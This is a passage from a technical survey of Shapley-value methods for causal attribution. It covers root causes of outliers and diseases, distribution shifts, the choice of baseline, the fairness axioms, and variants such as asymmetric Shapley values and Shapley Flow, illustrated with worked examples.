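$$v(S)=-\log P(\text{outcome at least as extreme after redrawing the noise terms in } S),$$

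where the other noise terms keep their observed values. If S is empty, the outcome is certain to be as extreme as it was, so v is 0. If S contains every noise term, v is the full outlier score. A noise term gets a large share if replacing it with a normal value would make such an extreme outcome much less likely. Its share is negative if the observed value made the outcome less extreme.

Suppose an alarm sounds only when two independent faults occur on the same day, one with a probability of 1 in 7 and the other with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Budhathoki and colleagues show that each fault's share is the negative logarithm of its probability. The shares are therefore 1.9 and 6.9, so the rare fault gets 78 per cent of the credit. The ordinary Shapley value would give each fault 1/2, like the two keys of the safe. The outlier version is based on the idea that a weekly event cannot explain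 one that almost never happens.

But a noise term with a larger effect doesn't always get a larger share. Let Y = 10·N₁ + N₂, where both noise terms have a standard normal distribution and both equal 2. N₁ then accounts for 20 of the 22 units in Y, yet the two shares are equal. With N₂ fixed, Y reaches 22 only if a redrawn N₁ is at least 2, and with N₁ fixed, only if a redrawn N₂ is at least 2. These two events have the same probability. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest that people credit N₁ because they would regard an outcome of 21 as the same outlier. They note that the problem fades as the number of variables grows.

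The researchers tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations and at least ten variables upstream of the target. For each graph, they created ten outliers by setting between one and five noise terms to 3 to 5 standard deviations above average. The method learned the equations from 2,000 normal cases, then ranked the causes more accurately than a simple rule based on how far each variable was from its own average. Its accuracy fell when the researchers deleted 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the arrows from the graph it used, but it never did worse than the simple rule. They warn against generalizing from this, because the equations were always linear and the method assumed linearity. They also based the true ranking on the size of each noise term's effect on the target, which is not quite what the method measures, as the last example shows.

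Budhathoki and colleagues also examined four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a measuring station just below where three English rivers meet. They set the flow there equal to the sum of the three upstream flows plus noise. They did not estimate the coefficients from data because the weather affects all three rivers and would bias the estimates. The upstream flows got almost all the credit. This is plausible, but an equation that adds up the upstream flows could hardly give any other result when those flows are also high.

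### Faults in the equations

A fault can also change how one variable responds to another. In the outlier method, this appears as an unlikely noise value because the usual equation no longer fits. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) treats the arrows themselves as possible root causes and separates the two kinds of fault. In *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024), Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues study systems that change over time, asking whether a failure would still have occurred if one part had behaved normally at one moment. They found more of the root causes by replacing both that part's equation and its noise than by replacing only the noise. Because each part at each moment is a separate player, they calculate only the effect of replacing one at a time. This ignores interactions, so the result is closer to a but-for difference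 than to a Shapley value.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. To explain an outlier, these methods must use their fitted equations at extreme values, where there are few data to fit them. The paper shows that the probabilities of outcomes under interventions are enough to find a single dominant root cause, without counterfactuals. Dividing the score among several causes is more demanding.

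### Root causes of a patient's disease

In medicine, the outcome is often a diagnosis rather than an extreme measurement. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl, 2023) describes a man whose wife dies in a car accident. He becomes depressed, starts drinking and develops cirrhosis. Depression and alcohol are causes of his disease, but the root cause is his wife's death. His grandmother also had depression, but this contributes little to his disease, because few people with such a distant family history become depressed.

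Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, score each possible root cause of a patient's diagnosis by the Shapley value of its noise term. The players are the noise terms, and v(S) is the patient's expected log odds of the diagnosis when only the noise terms in S are known. A variable is a root cause for this patient if it affects the diagnosis and its noise term has a positive Shapley value. Because the noise terms are independent, conditional and marginal Shapley values are equal, so the debate over which to use does not apply and the fast algorithms developed for SHAP can calculate the scores.

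The difficult part is recovering the noise terms, especially when nobody knows the causal graph. Strobl and Lasko assume that each variable has the form

$$X=m(\text{causes})+E\cdot\sigma(\text{causes}),$$

where E is the noise term and the functions m and σ give the average of X and the typical size of its deviations from that average. For example, blood pressure could be both higher and more variable in older patients. Their algorithm tests which pairs of variables are directly connected. It then looks for a variable that affects none of the others, recognizable because its estimated noise is independent of its neighbours. It stores that variable's noise, removes the variable and repeats the search. Finally, it trains a model to predict the diagnosis from the noise terms and calculates their Shapley values.

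Strobl and Lasko generated 1,800 datasets with 10 to 50 variables and 500 to 2,000 patients, and compared each algorithm's ranking of root causes with the true ranking. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, their new algorithm scored between 0.64 and 0.81 on average, and an earlier version that assumes linear equations scored between 0.57 and 0.71. All 1,800 datasets followed the form that the new algorithm assumes, and its estimated shares were less accurate on data that did not.

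Strobl and Lasko also tested the new algorithm on two real datasets. In records of 258 patients with a liver disease, the expected root causes of death were age and bilirubin, a substance that builds up when the liver fails. In records of women tested for diabetes, the expected root causes were age and blood glucose. Glucose is a reasonable choice only because the outcome is the diagnosis, not the disease. The algorithm matched these expectations better than its competitors, but Strobl and Lasko chose the expected answers themselves from medical knowledge.

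Strobl later derived the same kind of score from a counterfactual. He starts with the patient's actual noise terms e and asks how much lower the probability of disease would be, on average, if the noise terms in a set V came from a typical person:

$$P(D\mid e)-E\left[P(D\mid e_{\text{rest}},E_V)\right].$$

Here D is the diagnosis, e_rest contains the patient's noise terms outside V, and the average is over the population's values of E_V. The original calculation starts with a typical person and adds the patient's noise terms one by one, while the counterfactual calculation starts with the patient and removes them. Both give the same shares, as in the crash example.

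This gives the scores a counterfactual meaning without the wide ranges that Lee and colleagues found for counterfactual Shapley values. It avoids those ranges because the assumed form of the equations lets the algorithm recover each noise term exactly from the patient's records. Strobl and Lasko also assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, an assumption they acknowledge is often false.

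Strobl argues that these scores suit medicine better than the outlier method, which explains why a patient's symptoms are at least as severe as they are. A doctor wants to remove the disease, however severe it is. The total score is P(D | e) − P(D), where P(D) is the prevalence, so it depends on how common the disease is, although Strobl presents it as an advantage that it doesn't. If accidents and infections became more frequent, P(D) would rise while P(D | e) stayed the same for this patient, so the total would fall.

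### When a whole distribution changes

Sometimes an average shifts even though no single case is abnormal. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) treats the mechanisms as the players. A variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. Using data from before and after the change, the method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how the target's average changes. The value v(S) is the change in the average when only the mechanisms in S are new.

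Suppose the number of people who visit a shop each day rises from 100 to 200, and the fraction who buy something rises from 10 to 15 per cent. Daily sales rise from 10 to 30. With only the new number of visitors, there would be 20 sales, and with only the new buying rate, there would be 15. The change in visitors therefore adds 10 sales if it is made first and 15 if it is made second, so its share of the increase is the average, 12.5. The share of the buying rate is 7.5. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets a share of 0, even if changes upstream have greatly shifted the average of its variable.

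Two samples always differ slightly, so an unchanged mechanism could get credit by chance. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest first testing whether a variable still has the same distribution given its direct causes. If it does, one can estimate its mechanism from both samples together and give that mechanism a share of exactly 0.

In the simulations, the target was the sum of one to four independent inputs and a noise term, and a random selection of these had shifted by a fixed amount. The estimated shares were very close to the true ones with linear regression, but less accurate with boosted trees, a more flexible method, especially for large shifts. The order of replacement made no difference because the effects were additive, so the test shows how well the mechanisms can be estimated but not whether the Shapley average is a good way to handle interactions.

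*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the approach to a machine learning model that performs worse on new data. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses the same approach to rank the mechanisms that distinguish a system's current state from a desired one.

### Two answers about the pay gap

Budhathoki and colleagues also compared the incomes of men and women in American census data from 1994. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Almost all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. Education and the mechanism for income got shares close to 0.

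Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues applied the same graph to about 32,500 workers in 2015 and reached a different conclusion (*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, 2024). On average, women earned $7.91 an hour (24 per cent) less than men. Women's education narrowed the gap slightly and their occupations widened it by slightly more, but most of it came from different pay for men and women with the same education and occupation. For example, female managers with college degrees earned $13.77 an hour less than their male counterparts.

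The two results are not directly comparable because they are 21 years apart and used different estimation methods and measures of earnings. The first analysis recorded only whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, while the second used hourly wages. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues say that a large share for the wage mechanism could reflect discrimination, differences in bargaining or time away from work to care for children. The data include none of these, so the share doesn't explain the gap.

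Their main contribution is a more reliable way to estimate the averages, which can't be computed directly because no sample combines, for example, women's occupations with men's wages for each occupation. Like the double machine learning used for do-Shapley values, the new estimator combines a regression with weights, and only one of the two needs to be correct for each mechanism. In 1,000 simulated datasets with three variables, when the researchers misspecified either the regression or the weights, the estimator did as well as the correct one used alone. When they misspecified both, its errors were significantly larger.

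### What the data and the graph leave open

Intrinsic contributions, like counterfactual Shapley values, depend on more than the graph and the data. The models of the trader's bet and the coin toss produce the same data, but the coin contributes nothing to the uncertainty about whether the return is positive. The bet and the price movement contribute half a bit each, because neither alone gives any information about the return, but together they determine it.

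Janzing and colleagues defend this dependence on the equations with an example from cryptography. A message encrypted with a random secret key shows no statistical association with the original, but the original clearly contributed to it. The example shows why the two models should give different shares, but it doesn't help someone choose between them from the records alone. Researchers usually choose by assuming a form for the equations, such as additive noise. Treating mechanisms as players avoids this problem, because both models give the return the same conditional distribution and so imply the same shares when a distribution changes.

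All these methods depend on which variables the model includes. If X1 is missing from the chain of copies, its noise becomes part of the noise of X2, and X2's share rises from 0 to 1. In the same way, someone who didn't know about the first author would credit the second with both sections. Janzing and colleagues accept this as a consequence of asking what each variable adds to its known causes. A "root cause" is therefore only the earliest cause in the model. If the patient's records omitted his wife's death, his depression would become the root cause of his cirrhosis.

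## Choosing the baseline

A Shapley share depends on the baseline as much as on the players. Lee and colleagues give the example of explaining why the American economy grew by 2 per cent. The answer for someone who expected 5 per cent differs from the answer for someone thinking of countries where output fell. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research which found that explanations always answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is an alternative that did not, which the baseline supplies in a Shapley calculation.

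Changing the baseline can change how credit is divided between inputs. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two inputs that are both 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, the output is 0 unless both inputs are 1, so each gets 1/2. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit because the first is already at its baseline.

### Five kinds of baseline

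Zero is a common default baseline for a model's inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Zero degrees Fahrenheit is about 18°C colder than zero degrees Celsius, so two analysts could explain the same prediction with a baseline of "zero" and get different shares. If a dataset codes women as 0 and men as 1, sex gets a share of zero for every woman, and reversing the code gives it a share of zero for every man instead.

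Using the average as the fixed value avoids the coding problem, but a person of average height and weight gets a share of zero for both, even if the model relies on them heavily. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends the average for quantities that cannot be zero, such as the density of a material. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral value.

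An earlier observation is a suitable baseline for a system monitored over time, like the advertising system that Sharma and colleagues studied. They compared the day after Thanksgiving with the same weekday a week earlier, so their explanation included the effects of the holiday. If they had used the day after the previous year's Thanksgiving, the explanation would probably have left out most of those effects.

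Some methods, such as SHAP, average over a set of cases called a background sample. The sample can be any group, such as all loan applicants or only the successful ones. Other methods, such as that of Lee and colleagues, use a random case from the population as the baseline, so each variable's baseline follows its natural distribution.

The last kind of baseline is a normative standard, which describes what should have happened. Suppose a speeding car hits a cyclist who was riding lawfully, and the driver could have avoided the collision at the speed limit. If the baseline is that both people stayed at home, each gets 1/2, because the absence of either would have prevented the collision. If the baseline is due care, the cyclist already meets it, so the driver gets the full share.

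Data on how people usually behave can't supply such a standard. If 80 per cent of drivers speed on that road and the driver's baseline is drawn from what those drivers do, the driver's share falls from 1 to 0.2. When the players are agents or their actions, the baseline can be a whole policy, such as an optimal or default one.

The purpose of an explanation can also determine the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss an applicant who wants to know what to change after a bank has refused a loan. They suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for features the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then gets a share of zero, and the explanation covers only features the applicant can change, such as education. The model may still use age, so this baseline would be a bad choice for someone checking the model for age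 discrimination.

### Lightning and oxygen

Lee and colleagues use the example of a fire to show how the baseline can reproduce a common human judgement. The fire starts only if lightning strikes and oxygen is present, and both conditions hold. Let v(S) be the actual outcome (1) minus the expected outcome after replacing the causes in S with their baselines.

If the baseline has neither lightning nor oxygen, removing either one prevents the fire, so lightning alone, oxygen alone and the pair each have a value of 1. Each cause therefore gets ½·1 + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/2, the same as each key in the safe example.

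For natural baselines, suppose lightning is present with probability 0.01 and oxygen with probability 0.99, independently of each other. The coalitions then have these values:

| Causes redrawn | Probability that the fire still starts | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Lightning | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Oxygen | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.9901 |

The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{lightning}}=\tfrac12(0.99)+\tfrac12(0.9901-0.01)\approx 0.985$$

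$$\phi_{\text{oxygen}}=\tfrac12(0.01)+\tfrac12(0.9901-0.99)\approx 0.005.$$

The Shapley values for lightning and oxygen add up to 0.9901, which is 1 minus the usual probability of a fire. Lightning's value is almost 200 times oxygen's, although both were equally necessary for the fire.

This agrees with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who argued in 1986 that people prefer to cite abnormal causes. In a passage that Lee and colleagues quote, they wrote that a cause "must be an event that could easily have been otherwise". This preference enters the calculation only through the baseline. Redrawing oxygen nearly always gives oxygen again, so the comparison rarely includes a case without it. In a laboratory where sparks are constant and the staff normally keep oxygen out, both the probabilities and the shares would be reversed.

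If p is the probability of lightning and q the probability of oxygen, lightning's share is ½(1 − p)(1 + q). This share rises as lightning becomes rarer, as the normality property of Lee and colleagues requires. The property compares the same cause in two models that differ in how common it is, so it doesn't guarantee that the rarer of two causes in one model gets a larger share. If either cause alone would have been enough, as with the two rocks, redrawing just one changes nothing. Each cause then gets ½(1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are now the probabilities of the two causes, however different those are.

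What counts as normal can also depend on what the listener knows. Lee and colleagues describe a patient with asthma who goes to hospital after a hard workout. The doctor knows only about the asthma, and the patient's gym partner knows only about the workout. Suppose both were necessary, and one person in ten does such a workout, whether or not they have asthma. For the doctor, the baseline comes from people with asthma, so the asthma gets 0 and the workout gets 0.9. For the gym partner, the workout gets 0 and the asthma gets nearly 1. In both cases, the credit goes to the cause the listener didn't know about.

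### A background sample contains many contrasts

Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish Baseline Shapley, which uses one baseline case, from Random Baseline Shapley, which draws the baseline case at random from a distribution. The marginal Shapley value is of the second kind. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that its shares are an average over single baselines. For a background sample D,

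$$\phi_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}\phi_i(r),$$

where φᵢ(r) is the share of input i when case r is the only baseline. The proof is short. The value of a coalition with sample D is the average of its values with the single baselines, and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these values with fixed weights. It therefore makes no difference whether one averages before or after applying the formula.

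Merrick and Taly give an example similar to the fire example. A model recommends hiring an applicant for a removals company only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. It recommends a man who lifts well, and the background sample is the whole applicant pool.

| Baseline applicant | Fraction of the pool | Share of being male | Share of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
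| Man, poor lifter | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the pool | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model treats its two inputs in the same way, but lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex because 90 per cent of the applicants are men. Lee and colleagues count this effect as a virtue, while Merrick and Taly present it as an artefact of the data. Both can be right, depending on the question. Sex explains little about why this man did better than other applicants, because most of them are also men, but its value of 0.05 is misleadingly small if the question is whether the model discriminates. If all four combinations of sex and lifting are equally common in the baseline, each input gets 0.375.

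The conditional Shapley value is not an average of single-baseline Shapley values unless the inputs are independent, because it draws the missing inputs from a different distribution for each coalition. Replacing a sample of baselines with its mean usually changes the shares. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that the shares stay the same for linear models, but recommends averaging over many baselines for other models.

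The average can also hide disagreement between individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The time of day got an average share of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. But in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, the time of day had the largest share. The hour was busier than some baseline hours and quieter than others, so the positive and negative shares for time of day nearly cancelled.

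Merrick and Taly also examined a well-educated person to whom a model gave a low probability of earning more than $50,000. With the data as the baseline, education's share was −0.01. They then grouped the people in the baseline who produced similar shares. Education's share was −0.47 against one group that made up 2 per cent of the data, and +0.08 against another that made up 28 per cent. More than half of the people in the data were so similar to this person that every share was close to zero.

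A poorly chosen distribution can dominate the result. When Merrick and Taly drew every input evenly from its whole range, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 for the same person, compared with −0.03 when they used the data. This person had no capital gains, like more than 90 per cent of people in the dataset, but almost every artificial baseline person had some. The larger attribution came mostly from comparing this person with kinds of people who are rare in reality.

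### What an earlier day leaves unexplained

A single past observation is a more concrete contrast than a sample, but the shares need not add up to the observed change. Let u be the noise terms today and u' those on the reference day, and let x' be the players' values on the reference day. Sharma and colleagues split the change into two parts:

$$Y(u)-Y(u')=\sum_i\phi_i+\left[Y_{x'}(u)-Y_{x'}(u')\right].$$

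The term in brackets is the remainder, which comes only from the difference in noise. In Joe's case, it was −0.05.

The method assumes that noise is added to each equation. If the noise enters in another way, the size of the remainder can depend on which day's noise the calculation uses. For example, in the shop whose daily sales rose from 10 to 30, the number of visitors could be the only player and the unexplained buying rate the noise. At the new rate of 15 per cent, the 100 extra visitors account for 15 of the 20 extra sales, leaving a remainder of 5. At the old rate of 10 per cent, they account for 10, leaving a remainder of 10.

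Treating the noise as another player removes the remainder and gives the earlier shares of 12.5 and 7.5, but the part assigned to the noise still can't be explained.

According to Sharma and colleagues, shares that add up to the observed change indicate a well-chosen reference day. This seems a useful but weak check, because large differences in noise can cancel, and a day with similar noise may still be the wrong comparison for the question.

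### Hiding an influence

Because the background sample is part of the definition, someone who controls it can change the shares without changing the model. If the removals company compared its successful applicant only with other men, sex would get a share of zero, and each calculation would be correct for its baseline.

An auditor would easily notice a sample without women. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) developed a subtler attack on audits that explain why a model treats two groups differently. They biased the selection of background cases without being detected. On real datasets, this reduced the size of the sensitive input's share by up to 90 per cent. Unlike the attack by Slack and colleagues described earlier, this one does not require a specially built model. It leaves the model unchanged, so inspecting the model would not reveal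 it.

Rankings can also change without any attempt to deceive. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated SHAP calculations with different random samples of 100 background cases, the sample size that SHAP's tutorials commonly use. In one example, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. Two runs with the same model, applicant and prediction gave different top three reasons. The first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while the second gave savings, the current account and credit history.

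Hwang and colleagues found such disagreement across four datasets and several types of model, including for high-confidence predictions. They caution that the background sample may not account for all of it, since the software also sampled coalitions at random. Summarizing the data by a few typical cases made the results more stable, but it also changed the baseline, and the resulting shares could differ sharply from those calculated with all the training data.

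Merrick and Taly show how to detect this uncertainty. Each share is an average over baseline cases, so the spread of the values being averaged gives a confidence interval without any further Shapley calculations. For the bicycle prediction, 100 baseline hours gave the time of day a share of −10, with a 95 per cent interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to a range from 0 to 5.

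Some choices of background data matter much less. *RelShap* treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as negligible when both have the same distribution. This is consistent with the other findings, because two large samples from the same population represent the same contrast. A small sample represents that contrast imprecisely, and a biased sample represents a different one.

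### Stating the contrast

Sarpong and Commey argue that Shapley shares should depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They count this dependence as a failure only if researchers don't report their baseline or present baseline-dependent shares as uniquely correct. *OperatorSHAP* also advises reporting the baseline with the result, and warns that the shares from two baselines may be uncorrelated.

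Merrick and Taly recommend going further and writing down the contrastive question before calculating anything. They give the example of software that marks a student's work B+. The useful comparison is with work that got the next grade up, A−, rather than with everyone's work. They applied the same idea to a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28:

| Input | Share compared with all applications | Share compared with accepted applications |
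|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The main reason is the same in both columns. But the first comparison makes debt, credit score and income look irrelevant, although they contributed to the gap between this application and the accepted ones.

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey requires researchers who use a background sample to report its size and the distribution they drew it from. For sampled calculations, they should also report the random seeds and an estimate of the uncertainty. The attack by Laberge and colleagues suggests that the auditor should draw the sample in an audit, since a company could describe a biased one as random.

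Reporting a baseline doesn't show that it was the right one. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates these reasons by comparing each rejected applicant with applicants who passed. It considers two ways of choosing them and notes that neither follows from the Shapley rule. Even rescaling the model's scores can change the comparison, because it can change which applicants fall within the passing range from which the lender draws its references. For a fixed reference applicant, rescaling leaves the relative sizes of the shares unchanged.

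## What the axioms leave undecided

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms for fair division. The axioms apply only once someone has chosen a value function, so two analysts who agree on the players and the baseline can still divide an outcome differently. Some of the axioms are also less convincing for causes than for people sharing a profit.

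The axioms for do-Shapley values don't start from a value function, but they still require the shares to add up to an average effect. The axioms for counterfactual Shapley values require them to add up to the effect in the individual case. When there is only one cause, its share must equal the whole effect. For a patient who took the drug and survived, the drug's share is −0.19 using the average effect and 0.21 using the individual effect with a baseline drawn from the population. Each number satisfies one set of axioms and violates the other, so the axioms don't determine which number to use.

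Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Such conflicts are common. Krishna and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### Effects that causes produce together

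Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, examines what remains undecided even when every counterfactual outcome is known. Suppose a customer sees an ad, which leads them to see a second one. They would have spent nothing without the ads, $2 after seeing only the first and $3 after seeing only the second. Having seen both, they spend $9. Weitze's method separates this amount into three parts:

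- $2 is the direct effect of the first ad.
- $3 is an indirect effect, because the second ad produces it but the customer saw that ad only because of the first.
- $4 is an interaction, the extra spending that occurs only when the customer sees both.

The first ad clearly deserves the $2, but the other $7 required both ads. One could credit the first ad for starting the chain or the second for completing it. Weitze calls a division causal if it gives each cause its own direct effect and splits each joint effect in any proportion. Under this definition, the first ad can get anything from $2 to $9.

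| Division | First ad | Second ad |
|---|---|---|
| All joint effects to the first ad | $9.00 | $0.00 |
| All joint effects to the second ad | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| Shapley value, with the other ad held fixed | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Shapley value, with the second ad responding to the first | $5.50 | $3.50 |

Both Shapley values split the interaction equally, but they assign the indirect effect differently. Holding the other ad fixed gives the whole indirect effect to the second ad, while letting the second ad respond splits it equally between the two ads.

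Weitze proves that the causal divisions are exactly those with four properties. First, the shares must add and scale with the outcome. Second, a cause with no effect must get nothing. Third, a cause that always helps, and helps at least as much when the other cause is present, must not get a negative share. Fourth, the rule for crediting a cause that brings about another must also apply to one that prevents another. These properties exclude "last touch" attribution, common in advertising, which gives all the credit to the last ad someone saw, even if it had no effect.

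Shapley's symmetry axiom is not among the four. Adding it would narrow the range, but would not determine which of the two Shapley values in the table to use, because each satisfies symmetry for its own value function. Without symmetry, Weitze's range for each of the two people who open the safe is 0 to 1, so one of them could get all the credit even though nothing distinguishes them.

Weitze recommends reporting the whole range. Unlike the ranges for counterfactual Shapley values, it reflects disagreement about the question rather than a lack of data. Weitze found a wide range in an experiment on framing and a narrow one in an experiment on early childhood programmes. The design of the second experiment ruled out most joint effects.

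### Additivity and efficiency

In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) question the axioms themselves for yes-or-no outcomes. They study which records in a database are responsible for a "yes" answer to a query. As in the crash example, the standard method sets v(S) to 1 if the records in S are enough for a "yes" and to 0 otherwise.

Bienvenu and colleagues accept symmetry and the null player axiom but call additivity "nonsensical" for yes-or-no queries. The values of two queries with the answer "yes" add up to 2, and no yes-or-no query can have that value. Game theorists have a substitute axiom that makes the Shapley value unique again for such games, but Bienvenu and colleagues see no obvious reason to want it. They also question efficiency, because it makes the shares always add up to 1, so adding one relevant record changes the shares of all the others.

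Their alternative uses minimal sufficient sets, sets of records that are enough for a "yes" but would not be if any member were removed. One version splits one unit of credit equally among the members of each set. At the window, each rock is a minimal sufficient set by itself, so each thrower gets 1. At the safe, the two keys form a single set, so each person gets 1/2. The ordinary Shapley value gives the same shares in both cases.

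Yet these numbers are also Shapley values, for a game in which v(S) is the number of minimal sufficient sets that S contains. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every measure in their family is the Shapley value of some game. The axioms therefore don't determine a unique measure of responsibility. There is more reason to keep efficiency when the shares determine payments, since two throwers who each got 1 would together pay for the window twice.

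For numerical predictions, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that additivity suits models that add up effects but not models that multiply them. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average 0, every input gets the same share. For inputs of 100 and 0.1, each gets 5 of the predicted 10. This result is defensible because the expected product is 0 whenever either input is missing, so the inputs are as interchangeable as the two keys. With a fixed baseline of 1 for both inputs, the shares are instead 54.45 and −45.45.

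### Orders that put causes before effects

Symmetry can also conflict with what we know about causes. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, consider a variable that completely determines another. The two carry the same information about a prediction, so symmetry requires equal shares, but one might want to give all the credit to the cause. They therefore drop symmetry and let the user give each order π its own weight w(π):

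$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom hold for any weights on the orders, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Allowing only orders that put causes before their effects favours root causes, while allowing only orders that put effects first favours immediate causes.

Joe's exam score shows the difference. With last year as the baseline, encouragement and homework together raised his score by 0.55.

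| Order in which they are set back | Encouragement | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement first | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Homework first | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The disagreement concerns the 0.10 that encouragement contributed by making Joe do more homework. The ordinary Shapley value splits this amount equally.

Frye and colleagues used conditional value functions to explain a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they put age, sex, race and native country before all other inputs, sex got the largest share, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex gets credit for predicting occupation, working hours and marital status because it now always comes before them.

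Putting an effect first can also help detect discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two universities where women applied more often to the more competitive department. This was the only reason women had a lower admission rate at the first university, while men at the second also benefited from unrecorded referrals. When department came before gender in the ordering, gender's share was about 0 at the first university but not at the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not show whether the process was fair, because they generally give gender some credit in both cases.

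The method has other weaknesses besides the instability that Heskes and colleagues pointed out. It doesn't remove credit that comes from a hidden common cause. Shark attacks and ice-cream sales don't cause each other, so both orders remain and shark attacks keep their conditional share of 1/4. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the shares depend so much on what the user already knows. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would cancel the method's benefits, and recommend that an expert check the information. The software described in *shapr* (2025) offers asymmetric and causal Shapley values, and the user must supply a causal order for both.

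Putting causes before their effects seems most reasonable when the players are events in a known sequence and the question is what each added to those before it. It is less suitable for deciding where to intervene, because a later event sometimes gets no credit even though changing it would have changed the outcome.

### Credit for arrows instead of variables

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this choice by giving credit to the arrows in a causal graph. Until the method opens an arrow, the effect uses the cause's baseline value; afterwards, it uses the new value. The method opens each arrow in turn along a path from a starting variable to the outcome, then credits every arrow on the path with the resulting change. It repeats this for all paths and averages the credit over the different orders in which it could have followed them.

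For Joe, the arrows get these amounts:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Encouragement → score | 0.35 |
| Encouragement → homework | 0.10 |
| Homework's noise term → homework | 0.10 |
| Homework → score | 0.20 |
| Score's noise term → score | −0.05 |

The two arrows into homework carry a total credit of 0.20, as does the arrow out of it. The credits on the arrows into the score add up to the full change of 0.50, and so do those on the arrows leaving encouragement and the two noise terms. In general, for any cut that separates the starting variables from the outcome, the credits on the arrows it crosses must add up to the whole change. An arrow must also have the same credit in every cut that crosses it. Wang and colleagues prove that only their method satisfies these requirements together with versions of additivity and the null player axiom.

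One study applied the method to a model that predicts survival from health data on 9,932 people. For one 40-year-old, the conditional Shapley value of age was −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older, so learning the actual age lowered the predicted risk. The marginal and asymmetric Shapley values for age were both positive. The credit assigned to the arrows of the causal graph also showed how much of age's effect passed through blood pressure.

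Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, whereas asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial order. Wang and colleagues call their own graph of the health data an oversimplification. Lee and colleagues object that the method also assumes there are no hidden common causes.

The method also doesn't produce one share per cause. Adding up the arrows that leave each variable gives encouragement 0.45 and homework 0.20, which counts the 0.10 that passes from encouragement to homework twice. To get shares that add up to the total, the analyst has to choose where to cut the graph. A cut near the starting variables gives 0.45 and 0.10, and one just before the score gives 0.35 and 0.20. These are the same two divisions as before, so the analyst still has to choose between them, though the arrows show the choice clearly.

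### One cause or two

Suppose a kitchen fire has two causes, a faulty socket and a stove that the cook left on, and either alone would have started it. Each cause gets 1/2. One could also describe the cook's mistake as two causes, turning the stove on and failing to turn it off, both necessary for the stove to start a fire. The three causes have the same roles as the three inputs in the crash example, so the socket gets 2/3 and the cook's actions get 1/6 each. Describing the same fire this way lowers the cook's total from 1/2 to 1/3.

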